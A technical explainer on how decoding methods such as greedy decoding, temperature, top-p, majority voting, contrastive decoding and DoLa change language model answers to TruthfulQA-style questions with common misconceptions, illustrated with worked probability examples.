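# How decoding methods change a language model's answers to questions with a common wrong answer

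## Common wrong answers, and how a model's probabilities become an answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A separate rule, called the decoding method, uses those probabilities to choose the words of the answer, so the same model with the same probabilities can give different answers under different decoding methods. When a question has a common misconception (a false answer that many people believe), the human writing a model learns from contains both the misconception and the correct answer. The model therefore assigns some probability to each, and which one it gives depends partly on the decoding method.

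A common wrong answer to the question of how long to wait before reporting a missing person is 24 hours. ACT Policing's *Reporting someone missing*, an advice page from the police in Canberra, lists that wait as a myth, and Toronto Police advise people to report immediately because waiting can delay the investigation. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) put the question to LLaMA-33B, a language model from Meta, and always took the model's most probable next word. The resulting answer was to wait 24 hours.

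Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the model has only three ways to continue:

| Continuation | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "24 hours" (the misconception) | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| "no time at all" (the fact) | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| "I have no comment" (a refusal) | 0.2 | 0.10 |

### From scores to words

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes: a short word, or a piece of a longer one. Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and each answer in the table would take several, but it does no harm here to treat each as a single token. For every token the model computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

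p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y))

where z is the logit and the sum runs over all tokens y. One handy consequence is that the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. That quantity is the log-odds, taken here as fact against misconception, so it is positive when the fact is more likely. In the table it is 1.3 − 2.0 = −0.7, which makes the misconception about twice as likely as the fact. For an answer of several tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place.

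Greedy decoding adds the most probable token to the text, then repeats. With the table's probabilities, it always gives "24 hours". Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it would give the myth about six times in ten and the correct answer about three times in ten.

Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values sharpen it, and higher values flatten it. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, so people use "temperature 0" and "greedy" interchangeably.

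Truncated sampling discards the unlikely tokens, rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1, and samples from those tokens. The top-k version keeps the k most likely tokens, and the top-p version keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Setting k = 2 or p = 0.8 removes the refusal from the table and leaves the other two answers with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

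The logits come from training. A base model, such as LLaMA-33B or GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model used in many of the early experiments, is trained only to predict text, usually a very large amount of it from the web. To get an answer from a base model, researchers typically write a prompt containing a few questions with their answers, add the new question, and let the model continue the pattern. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following instructions and answering users, often based on human ratings of its answers. This training can shift the log-odds between fact and misconception before any decoding method is applied, so a result on a base model may not hold for an instruction-tuned one.

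### Falsehoods that a model learns by imitation

Some false answers come from imperfect learning. Given the problem 1241 × 123, GPT-3 produced 14812 (the product is 152,643). Nothing in the training text favours 14812, and a model that fitted the text better would presumably get closer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes this kind of error from what it calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely under the training text itself. If people write "24 hours" more often than the correct advice, a model that predicts their writing well should put more probability on "24 hours", so better learning can make this kind of error worse.

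GPT-3's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror changed with the model's size. The smallest model gave the tautology that you smash a mirror. A medium-sized model said the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. The largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

A better fit to the training data need not have this effect, however. People write differently in an encyclopaedia and on a forum, and a model that fits its data better should also be better at identifying which kind of text it is continuing. A prompt that reads like careful reference writing might then make the correct answer more likely. The effect also depends on the mix of training text.

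To test whether errors were imitative or caused by odd phrasing, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in their questions, keeping the form but removing the misconception. GPT-3 wrongly placed the origin of fortune cookies in China, but it answered correctly about chocolate chip cookies. On these control questions, truthfulness rose with model size in every family they tested, and paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little. These results are decent evidence against a problem with syntax, but weaker evidence against some weakness in handling meaning, as Lin and colleagues concede.

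The distinction also affects what counts as a remedy. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the training data or the supplied input. By that definition, the 24-hour answer is a factual error rather than a hallucination, because it agrees with plenty of training text. The paper points out that a model which abstains when uncertain avoids hallucinating without knowing any more facts. Similarly, a higher truthfulness score in the results below does not necessarily mean that a model knows more facts.

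### TruthfulQA and what its scores count

Most experiments on decoding and misconceptions use TruthfulQA, a benchmark built by Lin and colleagues. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies, with a median length of nine words. Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions to draw out imitative falsehoods, and supplied true and false reference answers for each. In the main task, a model writes a full-sentence answer under greedy decoding (a smaller set of runs used a higher temperature), and human raters judge it. As a cheaper way to score answers, they also trained GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model that agreed with the human verdicts on truth 90–96% of the time in validation.

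The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions. A human participant with internet access managed 94%.

"Truthful" has a special meaning here. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" gets full marks, and a model that said nothing else would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore rated informativeness separately: whether the answer gives information that reduces the uncertainty the question raises. The two ratings can come apart dramatically, as their human-rated results for GPT-3 show (all figures are percentages of answers):

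| GPT-3 size and prompt | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, default | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion, default | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion, default | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion, default | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| 175 billion, "helpful" | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

The famous 58% in the last row comes from the "helpful" prompt, which warns against common myths and asks for "I have no comment" unless the model is completely certain. Compared with the default prompt, it nearly triples the share of truthful answers but raises the share that are both truthful and informative by only about three points. Well over half of the truthful answers in that 58% give the reader almost no information. With no prompt, the same model did slightly better on the combined measure, at 23.4%. (The human participant scored 87%.) Even the default prompt includes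 a sample refusal, in reply to a nonsense question about the square root of a banana, so the model always has an example of a refusal to copy. This matters for contrastive methods because some of them raise the refusal rate.

The table's first four rows also show the result that made the benchmark well known, that larger models were less truthful. The largest GPT-3 asserted more falsehoods than the smallest, but it also gave slightly more answers that were both truthful and informative, 18.2% against 14.2%. Truthful but uninformative answers fell from about 23% to about 2%. The trend therefore combines an increase in misconceptions with a decrease in vague answers. The decrease in vague answers doesn't explain the whole trend, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers aren't possible. On that version, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 12% below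 a 125-million-parameter relative.

That decline with size has not held in later models. Lin and colleagues' appendix includes later models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI in which the largest sizes improve again. DeepMind's model, Gopher, was trained on text filtered more heavily for scientific sources, and OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early instruction-tuned model. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for honesty, and without that step the downward trend returned. A straight-line extrapolation in the same appendix predicted that an InstructGPT with 10^20 parameters would score only 48%, but much smaller models have since scored higher. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model at temperature 0 gave 70% truthful and 63% informative answers, as judged by another language model. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026)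 reports a score of 81.57 for a 35-billion-parameter model. These scores come from different judges and formats, so they don't form a single scale, but they have clearly risen.

Some of the rise may come from test questions leaking into training data, which is why Bang and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated. They also found incorrect reference answers. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, an entry in a Stanford database of benchmarks, lists the multiple-choice version as not saturated, but that listing is based on 150 models from an older leaderboard. Leakage matters less when comparing two decoding methods on one model, because both use the same probabilities. But it may have shifted those probabilities away from what ordinary web text would have produced.

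Small differences also need care because some verdicts are disputable. Lin and colleagues estimated that people would dispute 2–6% of theirs and warned that very small gaps between models could come from the evaluation alone. A two-point gain from a decoding method could also come from the evaluation rather than the method.

### The filter behind 437 of the questions

Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tested them on the largest GPT-3 with the default prompt. They drew several random samples at nonzero temperature and dropped every question that the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more questions, which they did not test on the model.

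The filter removed questions on which nearly every sample from the target model contains the fact. It kept those on which the samples disagree or are all wrong. The 437 filtered questions are therefore a poor guide to how often sampling gives the right answer on ordinary questions. The filter greatly lowered the target model's own score. Its average truth rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.284 on the unfiltered questions and 0.209 overall, which implies about 0.14 on the filtered ones. The filter also slightly exaggerated the decline in ratings as models get larger. On the unfiltered questions, the rating still fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, but it then rose slightly for the largest.

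### Multiple-choice scores

Many decoding papers report multiple-choice scores, which involve no written answer. The evaluator appends each reference answer to the question and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, the procedure that *TruthFlow* (2025) sets out. MC1 then checks whether the top-scoring option is the true one, and reports the percentage of questions on which it is. MC2 uses several true and several false options and reports the share of probability on the true ones:

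MC2 = (total probability of the true options) / (total probability of all options)

averaged over questions. A refusal cannot inflate either number in the way it inflates the truthfulness of written answers.

A weakness of MC2 is that it depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. If a true option scores −10 and a false one −9, the true option's share is 27%. Doubling both scores lowers that share to 12% but leaves the ranking unchanged. *CHAIR* (2025), a paper on detecting false answers, multiplies its scores by 300 before computing MC2 and notes that the factor has no effect on MC1. A method that only scales the scores up or down can therefore change MC2 without changing which answer comes first.

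The original options had a further flaw once people began showing them to a model together and asking it to pick one. Several false options were often paraphrases of one another, so the option that differed from the rest was a good guess. The benchmark's 2025 revision has two options per question, one correct and one chosen to state the misconception. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audits its 790 pairs with a simple classifier that is not given the question. The classifier uses six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, and picks out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy.

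The classifier built by Namjoo and colleagues relies mostly on negation to tell right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that this is partly natural, because the right response to a myth is often a denial. Still, a decoding method that made "no" and "not" more probable could score higher on this format without drawing any more facts out of the model. Namjoo and colleagues offer a reduced set of 476 pairs on which their classifier does barely better than chance, but it dates from September 2026, too late for most of the published decoding experiments to have used it.

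## What theory predicts for greedy decoding, temperature and voting

When each answer is a single token, temperature cannot move the fact ahead of the misconception, or behind it. Temperature T divides every logit, so it also divides the difference between any two logits:

log-odds at temperature T = (z(fact) − z(misconception)) / T

At temperature T, the sampler raises each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Because T is positive, this keeps the probabilities in the same order. If the misconception leads at temperature 1, it leads at every temperature, and only the size of the lead varies.

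Suppose a model gives the misconception a probability of 0.50, the fact 0.30 and one other answer 0.20. Setting T = 0.5 squares these probabilities to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so after rescaling, the fact's share falls from 30% to 0.09/0.38, or 24%. The table also shows the reverse case, with the fact at 0.50 and the misconception at 0.30.

| Temperature | Fact given when the misconception leads | Fact given when the fact leads |
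|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 66% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |

Raising the temperature helps little, because the three answers only approach a third each, so the correct answer never gets past 33%. Lowering it has a much larger effect, which can help or hurt. Changing the temperature adds no information about the question. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) notes that with two options, it is equivalent to sampling at temperature 1 from a model with a different level of confidence.

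A higher temperature can still raise a score. If the third answer is "I have no comment", TruthfulQA's truth rating counts both it and the correct answer as true. Going from T = 1 to T = 2 then raises the rating from 50% to 58%, but only about two of those eight points come from correct answers, and the rest come from refusals.

In real vocabularies, the remaining probability is usually spread over many unlikely tokens. If 200 stray tokens at 0.001 each replace the single other answer, the fact gets only 7% at T = 2, because flattening the distribution raises the strays' combined share far more than the fact's. Lowering the temperature slightly raises the fact's share from 30% at T = 1 to 33% at T = 0.8, but it falls to 26% at T = 0.5 as the misconception gains probability. So a small gain from a lower temperature doesn't show that the fact was the most likely answer.

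### What an average hides

A benchmark mixes questions on which the fact leads with questions on which it doesn't. Let a share q have the fact at 0.50 and the misconception at 0.30, and let the rest have the reverse. Then:

greedy accuracy = q

sampling accuracy = 0.5q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.2q

Greedy decoding is more accurate than sampling at temperature 1 when q exceeds 0.375. At q = 0.7, greedy decoding scores 70% and sampling scores 44%. Greedy decoding gains 35 points on questions where the correct answer is the model's most probable answer, but loses 9 points on the others, where sampling is correct 30% of the time and greedy decoding never is. Someone who asks mostly about popular myths could see only the loss.

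The choice of questions therefore largely determines which method looks better. TruthfulQA's filter, for example, lowers q for GPT-3 and so makes greedy decoding look worse than it would on ordinary trivia.

A lemma in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) implies that, when each question has only one right answer, always choosing the most probable answer, as greedy decoding is meant to do, leads to at most twice as many errors as sampling from the same distribution. If the most probable answer is wrong, it is at least as probable as the right answer, so the right answer has a probability of at most 50%. Sampling would therefore fail at least half the time on every question that greedy decoding gets wrong. For example, a model that is wrong on 20% of questions when sampled will be wrong on at most 40% when it always gives its most probable answer.

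### What truncation removes

Top-k and top-p sampling don't change the odds between the fact and the misconception if both remain after truncation, but they may remove a fact that has low probability. For example, if the misconception has probability 0.70, a second wrong answer 0.22 and the fact 0.08, top-k with k = 2 removes the fact. So does top-p with p = 0.9, because the first two answers already add up to 0.92. The fact then can't appear in any number of samples, whereas 16 samples without truncation would include it at least once with a probability of 74%.

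The min-p rule sets its threshold as a fraction of the top token's probability. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the methods compared. A fraction of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.07 here, which just keeps the fact, while 0.2 removes it. Contrastive methods use a similar cut-off, called the plausibility constraint. The order in which the software applies temperature and top-p can also matter. If it applies a temperature of 2 first, the three answers' probabilities become 0.53, 0.30 and 0.18. The first two together no longer reach 0.9, so top-p keeps the fact.

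### One wording against three

So far each answer has been one token. But the same meaning can be phrased in several ways, and greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, not the most likely meaning. Suppose the 24-hour myth has only one possible opening token, with probability 0.40. The correct advice can open with "There" (is no waiting period), "Report" (it immediately) or "You" (can call right away), each with probability 0.20. Greedy decoding gives the myth even though the model puts 60% of its probability on the fact. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the fact 60% of the time.

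Temperature can now change which meaning is more likely. At T = 0.5, the myth's 0.40 becomes 0.16 and the three correct openings become 0.04 each, so the fact's share drops to 43% after normalizing. The two meanings are equally likely at about T = 0.63. The log-odds rule still holds between any two openings, but not for a sum of openings.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, a study of multiple-choice tests. In one question, the model must choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model also gives probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and that leaves less for the listed wording. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked Canada higher when the option was written "U.S. of A." Picking the most probable option therefore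 favours answers with fewer paraphrases. To correct for this, they divided an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral cue, so that a rare wording is not penalised just for being rare.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that this competition can't change the answer if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, two options at 0.55 and 0.35 leave 0.10 outside and have a gap of 0.20, so reassigning the outside probability can't change which one wins. In the missing-person example, listing only the myth and one correct wording leaves 0.40 outside and a gap of 0.20, so reassigning it could change the answer.

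Prompts can reduce competition between wordings. When the prompt included the options and two worked examples, this competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of the instruction-tuned models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. But accuracy did not always rise with the probability on the listed options, and for some base models it fell substantially. TruthfulQA's usual scoring is less protected from this competition because the model never sees the options side by side.

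Neither paper used a dataset built around misconceptions, so their results don't establish that a myth has fewer wordings than its correction. This is plausible, though, because folk beliefs often circulate as set phrases, such as "seven years of bad luck."

### An early token can settle the answer

Greedy decoding's choice also depends on where the wordings diverge. If the three correct wordings in the last example all began with the same token, that token would have a probability of 0.60 and greedy decoding would choose it.

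Early tokens can also work against the fact. Suppose an answer begins with "You" (0.55) or "Report" (0.45). After "You", the model continues with "must wait 24 hours" 60% of the time and "can report it now" 40% of the time. After "Report", it always continues with "it immediately". The complete answers then have these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "You must wait 24 hours" | 0.33 |
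| "You can report it now" | 0.22 |
| "Report it immediately" | 0.45 |

Greedy decoding picks "You", then "must wait", and produces the myth, which is neither the most likely meaning nor the most likely complete answer. Sampling gives the fact 67% of the time at temperature 1 and 42% at temperature 0.25, so here too lowering the temperature changes which meaning is most likely.

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sampling at a low temperature is different from sharpening the distribution over complete answers. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token, then raises the total to a power. Sharpening whole answers raises the probability of each complete answer to the power before adding. Low-temperature sampling therefore favours tokens with many moderately likely continuations, while sharpening whole answers favours tokens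 with a few very likely ones. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) similarly explains that temperature does not account for how a choice affects the tokens after it.

Sharpening whole answers would help in the "You" and "Report" example. Squaring the three probabilities widens the lead of "Report it immediately" and raises the fact's total share from 67% to 70%. Sharpening would hurt in the earlier example, where the myth had one wording at 0.40 and the fact had three at 0.20 each. Raising those probabilities to the fourth power cuts the fact's total share from 60% to 16%.

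Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, describe the same pattern in reasoning problems that have several moderately likely correct solutions and one very likely wrong one. When they raised the probabilities to the fourth power before voting, accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 percentage points. In a representative case, the correct solutions gained probability overall, but the strongest wrong answer gained more.

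### What a majority vote converges to

A majority vote draws N answers and gives the commonest. More samples make the result more reliable, in the sense that the vote more reliably picks whichever answer the model favours. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove both halves of this. Write p₁ for the fact's probability and pₖ for that of each wrong answer k. If the fact leads:

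P(vote gives the fact) ≥ 1 − Σ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²)

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. If some wrong answer k is more likely than the fact:

P(vote gives the fact) ≤ exp(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²)

As N grows, the first bound approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. With the misconception at 0.50 and the fact at 0.30, the second bound says that a vote of 100 samples gives the fact at most 8% of the time. Bounds like these are loose, and direct calculation for the same case (breaking ties at random) gives:

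| Samples in the vote | Fact given when the misconception leads | Fact given when the fact leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 28% | 56% |
| 5 | 26% | 61% |
| 100 | about 1% | about 99% |

A vote of five is thus still fairly close to a single draw. Voting needs many more samples when the favourite has a smaller lead over the runner-up. In the version of the theorem in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), the chance that a vote of N samples misses the favourite is at most (number of answers − 1) × exp(−Nγ²/2), where γ is the lead. Halving the lead quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

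*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that voting accuracy over a whole benchmark converges exponentially fast to a limit as the number of samples grows. The limit is the share of questions on which the right answer has the most probability, summed over every line of reasoning that leads to it. For one-token answers sampled at any temperature, this limit equals q, the accuracy of greedy decoding. For longer answers the two can differ, because greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning.

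The result of a vote then depends on what counts as the same answer. If the myth has probability 0.40 and three correct wordings have 0.20 each, a vote on exact strings converges on the myth, while a vote that groups answers by meaning converges on the fact. But a vote by meaning also converges on the myth if the samples come from a temperature below 0.63, where the myth is more likely than the three correct wordings combined.

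The mathematics goes back to the jury theorems. As the number of independent jurors grows, their majority becomes nearly certain to be right if each juror is right more than half the time, and nearly certain to be wrong if each is right less often than that. Repeated samples from a model are like jurors who all have the same chance of being right on a given question, though that chance varies between questions. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) works out the consequences for questions with two possible answers.

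In one of Liu's examples, each sample has a 0.8 probability of being right on 60% of the questions and a 0.3 probability on the other 40%, so a single sample is right 60% of the time overall. Voting raises accuracy to 62.4% with three samples and 63.0% with five. With many more samples, accuracy falls back towards 60%, because the model almost always answers the first group correctly and the second group incorrectly. An experiment that stopped at five samples would show a modest improvement and miss the later decline.

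When the vote is wrong, a sample may still be right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), the vote was right in 78.4% of cases, while at least one of the 16 samples was right in 87.7%. Recovering the 9.3-point difference requires a way to recognise the right answer other than counting votes.

### Why greedy decoding is best for a calibrated model

There is still a good argument for greedy decoding, which is often the default for factual questions. Chen and colleagues set out the argument formally for questions about images, but their proof works equally well for text alone.

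Let m(a) be the model's probability for answer a, and r(a) the probability that a is correct. If m(a) = r(a) for every answer, greedy decoding is right with probability max r(a), and sampling is right with probability Σ r(a)². This sum is a weighted average of the r values, so it cannot exceed the largest. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, greedy decoding is right 50% of the time and sampling 38%.

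m and r need not agree exactly. Chen and colleagues define a decoding method's calibration error as the average absolute difference between m and r for the answers it gives. Greedy decoding is sure to do at least as well as sampling if the average confidence of its answers exceeds that of sampled answers by at least the sum of the two methods' calibration errors.

The premise nearly held in their measurements on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. For a small Qwen model, the top candidate averaged 87.6% confidence and was correct 86.2% of the time, while the second candidate averaged 7.8% confidence and was correct 7.4% of the time. Greedy decoding beat every sampling method they tried there. With LLaVA-1.5, an older and less well calibrated model, one sampling method beat greedy decoding on a different benchmark, by 35.67% to 34.78%.

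The premise fails for a common misconception, because the model's probabilities don't match the answers' chances of being correct. The model may give the mistaken 24-hour answer a probability of 0.50 and the correct answer 0.30. Sampling is then right 30% of the time, while greedy decoding always gives the 24-hour answer.

Calibration is usually defined as an average over many questions, because a model that is unsure of the answer to a single factual question could never count as calibrated on that question alone. In Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues' *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a model is calibrated if, among all the questions where its most probable meaning has a probability of 70%, that meaning is right 70% of the time. On 1,000 such questions, greedy decoding gets about 700 right and gets the other 300 wrong every time. On a test built from only those 300, the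 same model is 70% confident and always wrong. Calibration over the full set therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on a subset chosen because the popular answer is false. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) treats calibration for an individual input as impossible to guarantee, and checks it for groups of inputs instead.

We can also expect trouble with misconceptions in particular, because a model can learn them by imitating its training text accurately. Its probabilities then closely match what people write, which makes them a poor estimate of what is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some errors would arise even from error-free text, and they expect real text to produce more.

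*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) gives some direct evidence for this. It had models put their confidence into words and found that they were well calibrated on science exam questions but less so on TruthfulQA. This is suggestive at best, because the models are now old and a stated confidence isn't the probability that a decoding method uses.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models giving short answers were reliably calibrated by meaning, while instruction-tuned models and models that reasoned step by step often were not. Poor calibration need not hurt greedy decoding, which gives the right answer whenever that answer ranks first, however small its lead. If further training inflates a model's confidence in its top answer from 0.70 to 0.95 without changing the ranking, greedy accuracy stays the same. Sampling gives the top answer more often, so its accuracy rises towards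 the greedy figure on questions where the right answer ranks first and falls towards it where a misconception does.

The argument also assumes that a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Kalai and colleagues note that under this scoring, the best policy is to guess, and the best guess is the answer most likely to be right. Under TruthfulQA's truth rating, the best policy is instead to refuse every question, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

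## What theory predicts for contrastive and context-aware decoding

Temperature can't change the order of the fact and the misconception, because it rescales a single set of logits. Contrastive methods use a second set of logits for the same tokens, taken from a weaker model, an early layer of the same model, or the same model run without a supplied text. They favour tokens that score higher in the original set than in the second. This can move the fact ahead of the misconception or behind it.

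### The contrastive score

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, designed the method for writing long passages. The faults of large models, such as repetition and incoherence, are more common in small ones, so they scored each token by its log-probability under a large model (the expert) minus its log-probability under a small one (the amateur). O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a version that gives the expert extra weight:

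score(x) = (1 + β) × z_expert(x) − β × z_amateur(x)

Here z is the logit and β is the strength of the contrast. At β = 0 the expert decodes as usual, and as β grows the ranking approaches that of the original method. Subtracting the misconception's score from the fact's gives:

contrastive log-odds = expert log-odds + β × (expert log-odds − amateur log-odds)

Suppose the expert gives the fact 0.30 and the misconception 0.50, so its log-odds are −0.51. With β = 0.5, O'Brien and Lewis's default, the result depends on the amateur:

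| Amateur's fact and misconception | Amateur log-odds | Contrastive log-odds | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.60 | −1.79 | +0.13 | Fact |
| 0.20 and 0.50 | −0.92 | −0.31 | Misconception |
| 0.30 and 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.51 | Misconception |
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0 | −0.77 | Misconception |

In the first row, the amateur gives the misconception six times the probability of the fact, and the expert's ratio is enough lower that the contrast puts the fact ahead. In the second row, the contrast raises the fact's score relative to the misconception's, but not enough to change the greedy answer. It would change only if the amateur gave the misconception more than about 4.6 times the probability of the fact.

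In the last row, the contrast makes the fact less likely. The amateur gives both answers the same probability, so the contrast only multiplies the expert's log-odds by 1.5, which has the same effect on this pair as lowering the temperature to 0.67. Greedy decoding gives the misconception with or without the contrast, but sampling between the two answers gives the fact 32% of the time instead of 38%.

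So contrastive decoding helps the correct answer only if the amateur model favours the misconception more strongly than the expert does. The expert's probabilities are the same in every row, so they can't be used to tell whether this condition holds. Running the amateur gives its probabilities too, but these don't show which answer is true. If the labels in the first row were swapped, the expert would start with the correct answer and contrastive decoding would replace it with the misconception.

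Contrastive decoding can also favor a refusal. Suppose that, in the first row's example, the expert gives "I have no comment" a probability of 0.20 and the amateur gives it 0.02. The refusal is ten times as likely under the expert as under the amateur, and the fact is only three times as likely, so the refusal gets the highest score of the three answers. TruthfulQA would count it as truthful. Chuang and colleagues suspect this happened in their own contrastive runs, because the larger model was better at following a prompt that mentioned that reply.

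### The plausibility constraint

Choosing tokens by contrast alone can produce absurd choices. In an example from Li and colleagues, the token "NetMessage" has a probability of only about 3 in a billion under the expert, but it gets the highest contrast of any token because that is about 37,000 times its probability under the amateur. Contrast alone can also reject obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give the rest of "unicorn" a probability of nearly 0.99, so its contrast is close to zero and worse continuations outscore it.

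The plausibility constraint deals with both problems by keeping a token only if:

p_expert(x) ≥ 0.1 × (the expert's highest token probability)

The threshold is usually 0.1, and a higher threshold removes more tokens. "NetMessage" falls below it, and the ending of "unicorn" is the only token that passes. The constraint still allows large changes. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the expert tends to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", but the contrast selects the correct continuation, "1961", which has a probability of only 0.1.

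The constraint limits which misconceptions any contrast can correct. If the misconception has a probability of 0.50, the fact needs a probability of at least 0.05 to remain a candidate. Equivalently, its logit must be within 2.3 of the top one. Once the misconception's probability exceeds about 0.91, every other token falls below the threshold and the amateur has no effect.

Instruction-tuned models may often exceed this limit. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers each, and the tuned models between 560 and 2,061. In confident errors from Mistral and Qwen models, the correct token's logit was on average about 10 below the top one, while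 the constraint allows a gap of only 2.3. These were trivia questions, many about obscure people and places, so the gap may be smaller for a popular myth whose correction is also common in the training text.

### Contrast as extrapolation

Whether small models favour misconceptions more than large ones is an empirical question, and Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, show why it matters so much. They prove that if each token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, contrastive decoding gives the logits of a larger, hypothetical model. In the notation used here, that model's size is:

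expert size × (expert size / amateur size)^β

O'Brien and Lewis's main pair of models has 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. At β = 0.5, contrasting them imitates a model with about 430 billion parameters.

Extrapolating the trend from smaller to larger models is useful if the fact becomes more likely relative to the misconception as models grow. But in the GPT-3 family that Lin and colleagues first tested, larger models asserted more falsehoods. On any question where the misconception became relatively more likely with size, the hypothetical larger model would be more likely than the expert to repeat it. The GPT-3 trend is an average that may not hold for each question, and it hasn't held in later models, but it is a reason to doubt that a smaller model reliably shows what to subtract.

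Real logits don't have to follow a straight line, and Chang and colleagues call one resulting failure "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to "Bees", which both models favour. The expert also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", a rare word to which the amateur gives very little. The contrast then ranks "Invertebrates" first, which is not quite right because many invertebrates can't fly.

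The same thing can happen to a widely known fact. Suppose both models give it a probability of 0.60, while a wrong answer has 0.10 under the expert and 0.002 under the amateur. At β = 0.5, the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one fall from +1.79 to −0.16, so the wrong answer scores higher. The plausibility constraint doesn't prevent this, because the wrong answer's probability of 0.10 under the expert is above the threshold of 0.06.

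Besides smaller models, O'Brien and Lewis tried partly trained models and a badly prompted copy of the expert as the amateur. For misconceptions, the ideal amateur would repeat myths more readily than the expert, whatever its size. However, Chang and colleagues warn that if the two models were trained on different text, the contrast reverses the amateur's biases, including any that are correct.

### Layer-contrast decoding

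Layer-contrast decoding, or DoLa, does without a second model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer revises a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the text so far. After the last layer, an output head converts the vector into logits. Chuang and colleagues use the same head to read earlier layers. For each new token, the method works as follows:

1. Apply the output head to the vectors from a set of early layers, which gives a full next-token distribution for each.
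2. Compare each distribution with the final one, and select the layer that differs most. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
3. Score each token by the logarithm of its final probability divided by its probability at the selected layer.
4. Remove tokens that fail the plausibility constraint, with the final layer as the expert, and turn the remaining scores into probabilities.

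For the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, the candidate layers are the even-numbered ones in either the lower or the upper half, with the half chosen on a validation set.

Chuang and colleagues use the capital of Washington State as an example. The probability of "Seattle", a plausible wrong answer, stays similar throughout the layers, while the probability of "Olympia", the correct answer, rises in the later ones. If "Seattle" had a probability of 0.50 at both the early and the final layer, and "Olympia" rose from 0.05 to 0.30 (invented numbers), greedy decoding would give "Seattle". The ratio of final to early probability would be 1 for "Seattle" and 6 for "Olympia", so DoLa would give "Olympia".

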